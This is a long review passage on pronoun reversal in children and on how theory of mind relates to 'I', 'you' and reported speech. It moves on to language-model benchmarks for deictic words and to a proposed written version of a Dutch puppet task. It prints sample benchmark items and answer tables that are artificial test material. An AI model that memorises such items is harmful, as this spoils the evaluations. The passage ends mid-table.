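A signing child could also produce the right pronoun by copying. When a mother signs "you" to her son, he sees a finger pointing at his own body. If he reproduces what he sees, he points at himself, which is the correct sign for "me". Some autistic signers seem to copy this way. When children spelled words on their hands, the autistic group turned the palm the wrong way on 87 of 1,191 letters, though three children made 79 of those errors. The typical group did so on 11 of 1,742. In nearly all of the autistic group's errors, the palm faced the child who was signing, which is how a letter looks on someone else's hand.

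It is also uncertain whether pronoun reversal is rarer in sign than in speech. Typically developing deaf toddlers sometimes reverse pronouns between about fifteen months and two years, perhaps because they treat a point away from the body as a fixed name for themselves. *Comparison of Diagnostic Profiles of Deaf and Hearing Children* found only small, non-significant differences in reported pronoun reversal between deaf and hearing autistic children who spoke or signed.

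### Two early talkers who reversed "you"

The most detailed evidence on how pronoun reversal works comes from *Individual differences in pronoun reversal* (Evans and Demuth, 2011), which studied home recordings of a girl, Naima, and a boy, Ethan, talking mainly with their mothers. Both began to speak at eleven months and had exceptionally large vocabularies. Naima developed typically, but Ethan was diagnosed at five with Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism that does not usually involve delayed language.

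Over the whole study, both children reversed 79 per cent of their second-person pronouns. Naima would say "There's blueberry on your face" when it was on her own. They reversed "I", "me" and "my" far less often, Naima 3 per cent of the time and Ethan 13 per cent.

From the age of 19 months, Naima almost always reversed "you" and "your". At 28 months she reversed all 18 uses that the researchers counted, but at 29 months she reversed none of 20. Only 14 of her 256 reversals repeated something a parent had said, so imitation explains few of them. Evans and Demuth conclude that she thought "you" was another name for herself.

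Ethan was less consistent, and he was still reversing pronouns when the recordings ended just before his third birthday. He did so especially often when repeating something his mother had said, either just then or earlier. For example, he might say "Mommy will help you" when he meant that she would help him. He was much more likely to choose the right pronoun when making his own requests, such as "Can I erase this?" So he could use pronouns correctly, but often failed to adjust them when he seemed to be speaking from his mother's point of view.

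Both children reversed 79 per cent of second-person pronouns, but for different reasons. Naima's errors came from a wrong rule, so they are poor evidence of a lasting social deficit. The other child's errors came from a difficulty with perspective that fits his later diagnosis. An evaluator who knew only the scores would have missed this difference. However, nobody tested either child's understanding of belief, and pronoun errors would not count against the inference from correct pronoun use to social understanding anyway.

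Early talkers in general seem prone to reversing pronouns. Evans and Demuth describe a study by Dale and Crain-Thoreson (1993), who observed 30 precocious talkers aged 20 months for two hours each. Seventeen reversed a pronoun at least once. Even counting only correct uses, these 17 used "you" and its related forms more often than the other 13 did. A child who avoids "you" can't reverse it, so the children with no errors were not necessarily ahead.

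### Rival explanations of pronoun reversal

Researchers have proposed several explanations of reversal, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What the child does | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing | Repeats a phrase without changing its pronouns | Errors mainly in imitated speech |
| Pronouns as names | Takes "you" to be a name for herself | Consistent errors in speech and understanding |
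| Limited grasp of speech roles | Follows only the role she herself occupies | Pronouns for other people missing, not reversed |
| Shifted viewpoint | Speaks from the listener's point of view | Inconsistent errors with good understanding |
| Processing load | Knows the rule but loses track in a demanding sentence | Occasional errors in complex sentences, fading gradually |
| Language ahead of social skill | Starts using pronouns before grasping how the roles change | Errors in early talkers and in children whose social skills lag |

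Naima fits the explanation that children treat pronouns as names, at least for "you". David, a typically developing boy whom Oshima-Takane studied, fits it too. At 23 months he reversed all his second-person pronouns and 94 per cent of his first-person ones, and he misunderstood other people's pronouns too. The pronoun networks trained only on speech addressed to the child learned much the same rule.

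In both children, the errors ended around the time of a family trip, when they could hear more people talking to one another. The errors also stopped at almost the same age, so the cause may have been a change in the children rather than in what they heard. In *Mommy Will Help You*, Manda (2026) studied the speech of two mothers whose toddlers reversed pronouns, one autistic and one typical. Neither mother's use of "you" changed significantly between 11 and 35 months, and only the autistic child's mother used names less over time.

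Echoing explains only some of Ethan's pronoun reversals, since slightly fewer than half were imitations. It also does not fully explain the reversals of the 30 precocious talkers. Over half of their reversals occurred in imitated speech, but the children who reversed pronouns imitated no more than those who did not.

The idea of a shifted viewpoint comes from Chiat, who studied Matthew, a typically developing boy who often reversed pronouns in his own speech but easily understood other people's. Chiat suggested that he was deliberately speaking from the other person's perspective, perhaps anticipating what they would say. If so, his reversals show more skill with perspectives than they appear to. Evans and Demuth doubt that Ethan was doing this on purpose, given his diagnosis. They think he either repeated his mother's phrases without adjusting them or said what he wanted her to say.

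Dale and Crain-Thoreson proposed the processing-load explanation because the children they studied tended to make errors in more complex sentences. It fits children who make occasional errors, but Naima and Ethan reversed "you" too consistently for it to explain their errors. If Naima believed that "you" meant herself, a slip could even make her sentence correct, so a single correct use by a child like her would not show that she had learned the rule.

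A limited grasp of speech roles is a poor explanation for pronoun reversal because it predicts the wrong kind of error. A child who can't yet follow other people's roles should leave out the pronouns she doesn't understand, so the explanation does little to explain why some children confidently use the wrong ones. Girouard and colleagues found support for this explanation only when children were speaking.

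The remaining explanation is that these children's language develops ahead of their social skills. Evans and Demuth favour this explanation for early talkers, and Naigles and colleagues extend it to autistic children. An early talker may use "you" at 16 months, before she can follow how speaker and listener switch roles. An autistic child may start later but have social skills that are delayed even more.

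Naigles and colleagues measured social skill through joint attention, in which a child and a parent focus on the same thing together. The typical children started an average of 2.65 such episodes per visit, and the autistic children 1.38. The autistic children also reversed pronouns more often. Both differences remained when the researchers compared children with similar language, as the explanation predicts.

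Differences among the autistic children fit less well with the idea that pronoun reversal happens because language runs ahead of social skill. Those with larger early vocabularies reversed fewer pronouns in imitated speech, even after the researchers controlled for joint attention. If that idea were right, the better talkers among children with equal social skill should reverse more. Children who spent longer in joint attention they had started also tended to reverse less, but this result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. It comes from 15 children and the only one of eight analyses that produced a significant model.

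No single explanation covers all these children. It seems safe to say only that pronoun errors can reflect a social difficulty, as they probably did in Ethan, but can also come from a simple mistake about what a word means.

### The objection from simpler perspective-taking

A serious objection is that false-belief tests measure language as well as an understanding of belief. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech* (El Mouslih, Hodgins and colleagues, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 104 studies with nearly 9,000 children, in which language ability accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in false-belief scores, or 10 per cent after controlling for age. So a three-year-old might fail partly because of the language in the test. Pronoun use might also require only something simpler than understanding false belief, such as knowing what other people can see, want or attend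 to.

As Evans and Demuth report, Loveland (1984) found that children who used "I" and "you" correctly also tended to know that people in different places have different views. Ricard, Girouard and Décarie (1999) found a similar link in children between 22 and 30 months old. Those who were better at Level One perspective-taking, which means knowing what another person can and cannot see, also understood and produced personal pronouns better. A child with this ability knows that her mother can't see a toy behind a screen, but she may not know how a toy they can both see looks from her mother's side.

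A case study provides similar evidence. Schiff-Myers's daughter Lauren reversed pronouns from 19 to 25 months and began to use them correctly at about the time she started to pretend to be other people.

These results make it hard to claim that children's pronoun use has nothing to do with social understanding, but they don't show that correct pronoun use requires perspective-taking. According to the palm-reversal paper, the children in Loveland's study who showed perspective-taking ability did not reverse pronouns, which suggests that perspective-taking is enough to prevent reversal. The objection depends on the converse, that children who lack perspective-taking can't use pronouns correctly. One child who fails a fair Level One test but uses "I" and "you" correctly, including when speaking to different people, would refute that claim.

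The correlation could also reflect general development, since children's vocabulary, memory and attention all improve quickly between 22 and 30 months.

Simple perspective-taking might still help a child learn pronouns. To learn from other people's conversations that "you" can mean someone else, she has to notice who is talking to whom, and it probably helps to see where people are looking. In the sticker game, children who looked at the speaker did better with "your". Children need this skill to work out who the speaker and addressee are, but that does not make it part of the rule for "you". The pronoun networks needed nothing like it because researchers gave them the speaker and addressee as numbers.

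### Which dissociation survives

The evidence supports only a narrow dissociation, in which children can use "I" and "you" correctly in ordinary conversation before they can pass a standard false-belief test. This evidence comes mostly from typically developing three-year-olds, most of whom use the pronouns correctly but fail the test. The results from autistic children are consistent with this dissociation, but they add little without pronoun and belief scores for the same children.

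No one has shown that a child can master these pronouns without any understanding of other people. A child of two and a half who says "you" correctly may well know what her mother wants and can see, and the studies by Loveland and by Ricard and colleagues give some reason to think so. The dissociation is also limited to pronouns in ordinary conversation. A Dutch study did find a link between theory of mind and pronoun use in reported speech.

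A speaker can therefore use "I" and "you" correctly without being able to pass a false-belief test. Anyone looking for theory of mind in these words must either infer only a simpler ability, such as knowing what another person can see, or find harder uses of pronouns that a speaker would get wrong without understanding belief.

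## Children in whom pronoun interpretation goes with theory of mind

The best evidence that interpreting pronouns can involve theory of mind comes from children listening to reported speech. Overweg, Hartman and Hendriks (2018), in *Children with autism spectrum disorder show pronoun reversals in interpretation*, tested 46 autistic and 42 typical Dutch-speaking children aged 6 to 12. Typical children have used "I" and "you" correctly for years by age six. The researchers examined whether children of this age could still follow the pronouns when one speaker quoted another.

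### The puppet task

The children watched short films of three hand puppets, a dog, a pig and a frog, playing a game. One puppet decided who would get an object, such as a car. In the first 15 items, one puppet told another the decision. For example, Frog might tell Dog "You get the car" while Pig stood further off, facing away. A voice then asked who got the car, and the child pressed one of three buttons. Some items used "he" so that a child could not get "you" right just by picking whoever was not speaking.

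The main task had 30 items. Pig whispered the decision to Frog, and the child heard only an unintelligible murmur. Pig and Dog then changed places, and Frog told Dog what Pig had said. Half of these reports were in direct speech, such as "Pig said, 'You get the car,'" and half were in indirect speech, such as "Pig said that I get the car." In both examples, Frog gets the car. Each form had five items with "I", five with "you" and five with "he".

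| Pronoun in Frog's report to Dog | Who gets the car in direct speech | Who gets the car in indirect speech |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | Pig | Frog |
| "You" | Frog | Dog |
| "He" | Dog | Pig |

Each pronoun refers to one puppet in a direct quotation and a different puppet in indirect speech, so a child who treats a quotation as indirect speech will always give a recognisable wrong answer.

Both groups understood the simple statements and were almost perfect on indirect speech, but both made many errors on direct speech. In 98 per cent of these errors, the child chose the puppet that the pronoun would have referred to in indirect speech. Random guessing would have produced that choice in only about half of the errors, because there were two wrong buttons. The children were evidently interpreting Pig's "you" as if Frog were saying it to Dog. This is pronoun reversal in comprehension, and it occurred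 years after children normally stop reversing pronouns in their own speech.

Autistic children made more of these errors, especially with "you". Older typical children did much better than younger ones, while older autistic children were hardly better than younger ones.

Overweg and colleagues also gave the children stories about false beliefs and several tests of other abilities. Children who were better at understanding second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about other people's beliefs, interpreted the quoted pronouns better. So did children with better working memory. IQ and verbal ability were also related to pronoun interpretation, but inhibition (here, ignoring distracting information) and flexibility in switching between tasks were not.

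The link with second-order belief remained when the researchers took age, IQ and verbal ability into account, so a general advantage for older or brighter children does not fully explain it. But the link was weaker in older autistic children than in older typical children, and all these measures together did not fully explain why the autistic group had more trouble with "I" and "you".

### Two shifts of perspective

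Overweg and colleagues suggest that quoted pronouns and second-order beliefs go together because both require two shifts of perspective. To interpret the quoted "you", a child must first take Frog's position and then Pig's. To work out where Ayla thinks Murat will look for his chocolate, a child must consider Ayla's view and then Murat's view as Ayla sees it.

This is plausible, but the second shift in the puppet task need not be a shift to anyone's beliefs. "You" refers to Frog whatever Pig believes about the car. The listener needs to know who said the quoted words and to whom, and can then apply the ordinary rule for "you" to that earlier conversation. Both tasks clearly involve one situation inside another, which the child has to keep apart. That would also explain why working memory mattered.

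Alternatively, some children may not have noticed that Frog was quoting. Dutch marks direct speech with word order and a wider range of pitch, and autistic children may be less sensitive to such cues. Overweg and colleagues reply that the autistic children coped well with the grammar of indirect speech. But this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a child who heard every report as indirect would also score almost perfectly on indirect speech, and would make exactly the errors that the researchers found.

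### "Him" and "himself"

A second Dutch study, which shares two of its three authors with the first, examined non-deictic pronouns. Kuijper, Hartman and Hendriks (2021), in *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition*, tested 47 autistic children, 36 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 38 typical children, again aged 6 to 12. Each child saw a picture of two animals, heard a sentence such as "The elephant is hitting him", and said whether the sentence matched the picture. If the elephant was hitting itself, the right answer was no.

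Typical children answered correctly for such mismatched pictures 87 per cent of the time, autistic children 84 per cent and children with ADHD 75 per cent. The differences between the groups were not significant. All three groups were nearly perfect with "himself", and they made almost no errors when they described similar pictures in their own words.

On one theory, a listener rules out the wrong meaning of "him" by thinking about what the speaker could have said instead. A speaker who meant that an elephant was hitting itself would have said "himself". If so, children who are good at reasoning about other minds should make fewer errors in interpreting "him".

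Kuijper and colleagues tested this with stories such as one about a bake sale. Sam and Maria both believe the sale has cookies. While Maria is away, Sam hears that it has apple pie. Maria then discovers, without Sam knowing, that it has only waffles. The question is what Maria thinks Sam believes, and the answer is cookies, because she doesn't know he heard about the pie.

Children who did better on these second-order questions made fewer pronoun errors, as did children who were better at stopping themselves from pressing a button. But both links weakened and were no longer significant when the researchers added age to the analysis. Working memory was not significantly linked to pronoun errors.

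The comparison between groups also counts against the idea that interpreting pronouns depends closely on theory of mind. The autistic children and those with ADHD answered about 55 per cent of the second-order questions correctly, compared with 78 per cent for typical children, but they did not do significantly worse with "him". German-speaking children don't have this difficulty with "him", and they are unlikely to be so far ahead of Dutch children in theory of mind. Kuijper and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what a speaker could have said may become an automatic part of grammar. Someone could then interpret "him" correctly without considering the actual speaker's mind.

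The two Dutch studies had different results for memory and inhibition, perhaps partly because they measured inhibition differently. Both found a link between pronoun interpretation and second-order belief, but after adjusting for age, the link remained only in the first study.

### Social connection and the choice of pronoun

Other researchers have compared children's use of pronouns with their broader social understanding. Hobson, Lee and Hobson (2010), in *Personal pronouns and communicative engagement in autism*, studied 15 autistic children and adolescents and 15 others of similar age and vocabulary who had learning disabilities. In one task, the child and an experimenter built a tower of blocks together while a second experimenter built another. The experimenters then asked questions that gave the child a chance to say "we", "you" or "he".

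The two groups said "we" about equally often, although a rater watching the videos judged the autistic children to be less connected with their partner. Within each group, the children who seemed more connected used "we" more, with a correlation of 0.88 in both. Hearing the children say "we" may have influenced the ratings. When new raters watched without sound, the correlation was 0.55 for the autistic group and 0.42 for the other group, and only the autistic group's correlation was significant.

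Nine of the 15 comparison children used "he", "him" or "his" at least once, but only three of the autistic children did. Yet the autistic children almost always understood "he" when an experimenter said it. In this study, social engagement seems to have affected which pronouns the children chose more than whether they knew what the pronouns meant.

Mazzaggio (2016), in *The Theory of Mind's role in pronoun acquisition*, directly compared pronouns with theory of mind in 17 typical Italian children aged 38 to 70 months. Each child drew one card naming either the child or the experimenter and another showing something to bring to a party, then said who would bring it. The children produced "I" correctly 84 per cent of the time and "you" 68 per cent.

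After Mazzaggio controlled for age, children's total scores on seven theory-of-mind tasks correlated at 0.63 with correct use of "you". The correlation with correct use of "I" was 0.45 and did not reach statistical significance. This fits Wechsler's account, in which people need theory of mind to say "you" but not to say "I".

But with only 17 children, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.86. That range includes the correlation for "I", so the study can't show that the two pronouns differ. Mazzaggio also did not control for grammar, which was related to both pronouns and theory of mind. Two of the 21 correlations between individual tasks and pronoun scores were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the two involved a false-belief task, but another false-belief task correlated only weakly with "you" (0.22).

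### How language might help children understand belief

Researchers usually read these studies as evidence that theory of mind helps children with pronouns, but the influence could run from language to theory of mind. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) argue that sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread" give children a way to represent false beliefs. That sentence can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can be true only if she baked the bread.

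Linguists call the clause "that she baked the bread" a complement. Children can learn how complements work from the verb "say", because they can hear what someone says and compare it with the facts. They can then use the same structure with "think", although they cannot observe the belief directly.

Three-year-olds find such sentences hard. In one example, a woman says she has found her slipper, but it is really a mouse. When an experimenter asks what she said she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "a mouse", even though they could answer correctly by repeating what they have just heard. Four- and five-year-olds correctly answer "a slipper".

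De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children from American preschools, most from low-income families, at the beginning of a school year, when they were about four and a half, and again at the end, when they were just over five. The children answered 14 questions about false beliefs, some of which used pictures and very little language. At the end of the year, children who understood complements better also did better on the false belief questions, even after the researchers accounted for vocabulary, inhibition and earlier belief scores.

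The evidence over time is less clear. In the main model, early understanding of complements did not directly predict later false-belief scores. It predicted later understanding of complements, which was related to false-belief scores measured at the same time. In a simpler analysis, early vocabulary predicted later false-belief scores better than early understanding of complements did (standardised coefficients of 0.26 and 0.14). So the strongest evidence for complements is a correlation between two abilities at the same age, which can't by itself show which one helped the other.

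Several training studies have found that teaching children complement sentences improves their false-belief reasoning, though others did not find an effect specific to complements. Children learning Cantonese do poorly on the complement test even at six, and complements do not seem to be a prerequisite for understanding false belief in that language. In an earlier review of 18 studies that compared complements with general language ability, general language was the better predictor in 10, six of which were studies of Cantonese or Korean.

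The account does not explain the errors in the puppet task, because "Pig said that I get the car" contains a complement and the Dutch children found such sentences easy. But the account does show how children's understanding of reported speech and of beliefs could be related even if their skill with reported speech does not come from theory of mind.

### Deaf children who learned to sign late

Stronger evidence that language contributes to belief reasoning comes from deaf children, whose access to language varies greatly. Those with deaf parents usually see fluent signing from birth, but those with hearing parents may not learn a sign language until much later. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews a study by Peterson and Siegal in which children took three false-belief tasks.

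| Group | Average age | Tasks passed out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Late signers | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

Teachers rated the late and native signers' language about equally, so current language skills do not seem to explain the difference. Peterson and Siegal point instead to conversation at home, where native signers can talk fluently about things out of view, including what people think.

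Later access to language matters too. In a study in Estonia and Sweden, native signers at schools that used both sign and speech scored 82 per cent on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, the same as hearing children, while those at schools that taught through speech scored 56 per cent. In Nicaragua, 10 of 11 people who had learned the national sign language before the age of ten passed a false-belief test with pictures, compared with 4 of 11 who had learned it after the age of twelve, even though both groups told stories of similar linguistic complexity.

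Some deaf adults have never learned an established language and communicate with gestures of their own. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that such adults can work out what another person sees and how an object looks from that person's side, but that years of watching other people had not given them an understanding of false belief. Taking someone's visual perspective is evidently not enough for understanding what they believe.

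Conversation may help in ways that have little to do with complements. Meristo and Surian list a small study of deaf and hearing children just under two, in which researchers tracked eye movements instead of asking questions. The hearing children did better than the deaf children when a character had a false belief, but not when the belief was true. Children of that age have not mastered complements, so if the result holds up, something else about early conversation must be responsible. However, most studies of deaf children are small, and some did not measure language well.

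### What a correctly interpreted quotation shows

If a nine-year-old gets every direct-speech item in the puppet task right, it is reasonable to think she is more likely to understand second-order beliefs. She is also more likely to have a good working memory and strong verbal skills. *Prerequisites of Third-Person Pronoun Use in Monolingual and Bilingual Children With Autism* (Meir and Novogrodsky, 2019), a study of 85 Hebrew-speaking children aged four to nine, illustrates how these abilities overlap. Grammar was the main predictor of how well the 27 autistic children used third-person pronouns. Theory of mind and working memory also helped to predict their use of subject pronouns such as "he", but not object pronouns such as "him".

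These abilities develop together in children but need not in a language model. A model can refer back to every word of a short passage, and written text usually marks direct speech with quotation marks, whereas the Dutch children had to recognise it by ear. A model may therefore be able to interpret a quoted "you" without understanding second-order beliefs.

An evaluator could rebuild the puppet task as written questions for a language model. A high score would show that the model can apply the rules for pronouns to the right conversation, but not that it tracks beliefs. No puppet in the game has a false belief, and a model that tracked only who said what to whom would give the same answers.

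## Testing a model's perspective-shifting language

A model can use "I" and "you" correctly throughout a long conversation and still have the wrong rule for them. Some of the pronoun networks, for example, treated "you" as the child's name. To detect this kind of error, an evaluator needs test items on which a wrong rule produces a wrong answer.

### Reported speech with misleading context

In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested models on "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow" with 1,600 two-choice questions, 400 for each word. In one item, a student called Stephen introduces his friend Adam and describes what Adam says about the coming exams. In the direct version, Stephen reports, "Adam says, 'I will get good grades'", and the right answer to "Who will get good grades?" is Adam. In the indirect version, Stephen reports, "Adam says that I will get good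 grades", and the right answer is Stephen.

Each version follows one of two contexts. Either Adam admires how hard Stephen works, or Adam gets the best marks in the class and brags about it. In the second context, readers would naturally expect Adam to be talking about himself. But the rule for "I" doesn't depend on who is likely to do well, so the context should make no difference. A model that guesses from plausibility will be right only when the context favors the correct answer.

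The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which came out in 2024.

| Word | Accuracy on indirect reports | Accuracy on direct quotations |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 99% on average | Above 94% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 89% for Claude, between 17% and 78% for DeepSeek depending on context |
| "You" | 92% for Gemini, the best of the four | Lower than on indirect reports for every model |
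| "Here" | Above 96% with one kind of context, below 2% with the other | From 37% for GPT-4o to 97% for DeepSeek |
| "Tomorrow" | Very high for every model | 0% for Claude and Gemini, very low for the others |

In 2024, most leading models had mastered "I" in both kinds of report, but none had mastered the other three words. They based their answers about "here" in indirect reports almost entirely on the context.

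The scores for "tomorrow" come from a fixed bias toward the narrator's perspective. In one item, the narrator recalls that when they spoke last summer, Donald mentioned that Carl would be having his visa appointment tomorrow. In this indirect version, "tomorrow" means the day after the narrator speaks, so the appointment is still to come. If the narrator quotes Donald directly, "tomorrow" means the day after last summer's conversation, so the appointment is over. Claude and Gemini chose the answer that fit the narrator's "tomorrow" every time, GPT-4o did so 94 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek 83 per cent.

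A model that chooses that option with probability *q*, whatever the sentence, will score *q* on indirect reports and 1 − *q* on direct quotations, so the average of the two is always one half. A *q* of 1 gives Claude's scores, which are perfect on indirect reports and zero on direct quotations. The perfect score would suggest mastery if it were read alone.

The paper's sample items for "tomorrow" also label the two answer options the wrong way round, giving "will do it in the future" as the reading from Donald's position. If the scoring used the same labels, the models were always answering that the appointment was in the past, which was right for the quotations and wrong for the indirect reports. One fixed answer explains the scores either way, but we can't tell which answer it was. The samples for "you" contain the same mistake.

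GPT-4o wrote the items, the researchers checked a quarter of them, and no people took the test. The lack of human scores matters most for "here". In one item, a narrator in a Denver café says that when she was in Milwaukee with Deborah, Deborah said that Jennifer wanted to attend a conference here. By the rule, "here" means Denver. But if the preceding sentences are all about how few Milwaukee conferences Jennifer has attended, some readers may well choose Milwaukee. A model that makes the same choice is not obviously worse at English than those readers.

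### A Turkish test and the problem of unequal answers

The earlier study *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman, 2024) shows how the mix of correct answers in a test can distort a model's score. It uses a feature of Turkish that English lacks. In some Turkish clauses, "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean either that the speaker graduated or that Burak did, and listeners decide from context. In another type of clause, "I" can only mean the speaker. The study's 156 questions cover both types.

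GPT-4 answered 88 per cent of questions correctly where the grammar allows both readings, but only 55 per cent where it allows one. Context influenced its answers even where only one reading was possible.

The right answer was "the speaker" in three-quarters of the questions, so a program that always gave that answer would score 75 per cent. GPT-4 scored 72 per cent overall, and Cohere's multilingual model Aya scored 76. Balanced accuracy corrects for the uneven mix of answers by measuring accuracy separately for each right answer and averaging the results.

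| | Right when the answer is the speaker | Right when the answer is the other person | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "the speaker" | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Aya | 84% | 50% | 76% | 67% |

Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking of the two models and gives the trivial program an appropriately low score. The researchers also filled in random names, and they shuffled the answers because some models favour options in certain positions.

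### "Mine", "yours", "this one" and "that one" in a scene

Testing possessives and demonstratives requires a scene with objects in it. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* compared 360 adults with seven models that accept both images and text. Each picture showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. The participant played one of the children and chose among four messages, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". In the demonstrative task, the messages ended in "this one" or "that one". In a third task, the participant only had to name the object. Random guessing would be correct a quarter of the time.

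Most models named objects about as well as people did. With possessives, people were right 93 per cent of the time and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, was right 85.7 per cent of the time. With demonstratives, people scored 83 per cent and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 70.2 per cent. The paper appeared in its final form in July 2026, but the models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

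To see what the models had been relying on, the researchers then removed the part of the prompt that told a model which character's viewpoint to adopt. The three best models (GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3) did clearly worse without it. The other four hardly changed or improved slightly, which suggests that they had not been using the viewpoint properly.

Every model became less accurate with possessives when the researchers removed the text saying who owned what. Accuracy hardly fell when they instead put the same green square around every object, so that the picture no longer marked the target. The models evidently relied mainly on the text to understand the scene. A model that fails a picture item may therefore have trouble with the picture rather than with the word "mine". An evaluator who wants to test the words should first describe the scene in writing, then add pictures as a separate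 test.

The three best models improved greatly on possessives, coming close to human accuracy, when the prompt told them to reason step by step about who was speaking, whose preference it was and who owned the object. Four solved examples without such reasoning helped only GPT-4o and made the other two worse. On demonstratives, instructions helped two of the three slightly, mostly because the models chose better between "I" and "you". They still confused "this one" with "that one".

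It is worth running the test both with and without instructions. With instructions, it measures whether a model can apply a rule that someone has just spelled out. In ordinary use the model must apply the rule unprompted, which only the test without instructions measures.

The researchers present the use of these words in their introduction as a direct test of whether models have theory of mind, but they state in their limitations section that the multiple-choice task is not intended to assess it. The second statement fits the task better. The prompt gives the speaker and the direction of gaze, and no character believes anything false, so a model could get every item right by combining facts from the prompt.

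### Why people should take the test too

*Using Perspectival Words* had a single right answer for each item. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* compared the whole spread of answers from models and people, because people disagree about the answers. In its English items, the participant is Ava, who stands at one end of a long table with Irie at the other. A plate of fruit sits near each of them, and a third is in the middle. One of the two says "Eat this plate" or "Eat that plate", someone eats it, and the participant says which plates are left.

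When Ava spoke, about four in five English speakers interpreted "this" and "that" from her position. When Irie spoke, fewer than two-thirds used Irie's position, and about a third still used Ava's. A model that used Irie's position 65 per cent of the time in these cases would score poorly against an answer key, but its responses would be similar to those of English speakers.

The researchers tested five models available in November 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max. All five often answered that every plate remained. Qwen3 Max did so at least 76 per cent of the time in English, while people almost never did. The researchers conclude that the models do not understand the contrast between near and far. That conclusion seems too strong. Someone has just eaten one of the three plates, so the answer is wrong whatever "that" means, and a model that gives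 it may have misunderstood another part of the question.

The models did better with phrases like "that plate of yours". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered from the speaker's position 94 per cent of the time, whether the speaker was Ava or Irie. English speakers did so less consistently, 89.5 per cent of the time for Ava and 67.5 per cent for Irie.

### More recent models

*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested newer models on the word "previous", whose reference depends on a point in time. In the test, an AI assistant proposes to raise a patient's dose from 20 to 25 milligrams, and must name the previous dose to return to if there are side effects. The patient's record contains the line "Previous Dose: 15mg", which was correct when it was written, but once the patient moves to 25 milligrams, the previous dose will be 20. A checker reports an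 error in the assistant's answer, and the model has to say whether the checker is right.

Each of these ten scenarios had three versions. The checker was wrong in one version and right in the other two, so a model that always agreed with it would have an overall accuracy of 67 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy of 15.6 per cent. A model whose answers didn't depend on the items would be expected to score 50 per cent, so GPT-5.2 was using the items but applying the wrong rule. It relied on the field labelled "Previous". At its highest reasoning setting, it reached 94.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 94 per cent at every setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 98 and 100 per cent, although Ekekezie had used it to help write the items.

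A score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the model could reason before answering. Oğuz and colleagues told their models to reply with one of the two options and nothing else, which may have lowered the English scores for "you", "here" and "tomorrow".

A perfect score on the "previous" items would not prove that a model had worked out the right point in time. As Ekekezie points out, the correct value was always in the field labelled "Current". A model could get every item right by always looking up that field. To rule this out, the test would need some scenarios where the correct value appears under a different label.

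Ekekezie also used a separate model to classify the explanations that came with the wrong verdicts. In one version, the checker had spelled out the correct reading, but the models still rejected it 178 times. They mentioned the correct reading in all 178 explanations, and in nearly all of them they then set it aside in favour of the label. A model that gets an item wrong may therefore have found the right referent and then rejected it, so the explanations are worth reading.

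Two other studies give less detail. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested four models on several thousand logic problems, and they generally did well. But according to Ekekezie, problems with words such as "you", "there" and "tomorrow" became harder for most of the models when the stated point of view was reversed. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models partly adapt when the reference point of "now" moves, but less reliably for more distant events.

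None of these studies repeats the English test of "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow" on a model from 2026. Newer models have replaced all those named above, so an evaluator has to test the model they want to assess and record the date with the result.

### The puppet task as a written test

The task that Dutch children found so hard is easy to write as text. In it, Pig tells Frog in a whisper who gets the car, and Frog reports this to Dog.

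| Frog's words to Dog | Right answer | Answer from Frog's position |
|---|---|---|
| Pig said, "I get the car." | Pig | Frog |
| Pig said, "You get the car." | Frog | Dog |
| Pig said that I get the car. | Frog | Frog |
| Pig said that you get the car. | Dog | Dog |

The last column shows the answers of a model that interprets every pronoun from the current speaker's position. The model gets all the indirect items right and all the direct ones wrong, so it scores 50 per cent if the test has equal numbers of each.

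This model gets every indirect item right and every direct item wrong, so it scores 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. Guessing among three puppets would score about 33 per cent. On 120 items, a standard significance test would show that the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that the model had a partial grasp of reported speech. The total also depends on the mix of items. With three indirect items for every direct one, the same model would score 75 per cent.

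Frog is the right answer in two of these four items, so a model that always answers "Frog" also scores 50 per cent. Adding two items with "he" solves this problem. "He" is Dog in direct speech and Pig in indirect speech, so each puppet is then the right answer in two of the six items.

The evaluator can also score the items in pairs, giving credit only if the model gets both the direct and the indirect version of a report right. A model that guessed would get both right one time in nine. The table shows how the six items distinguish different strategies.

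| Strategy | Indirect | Direct | Overall | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
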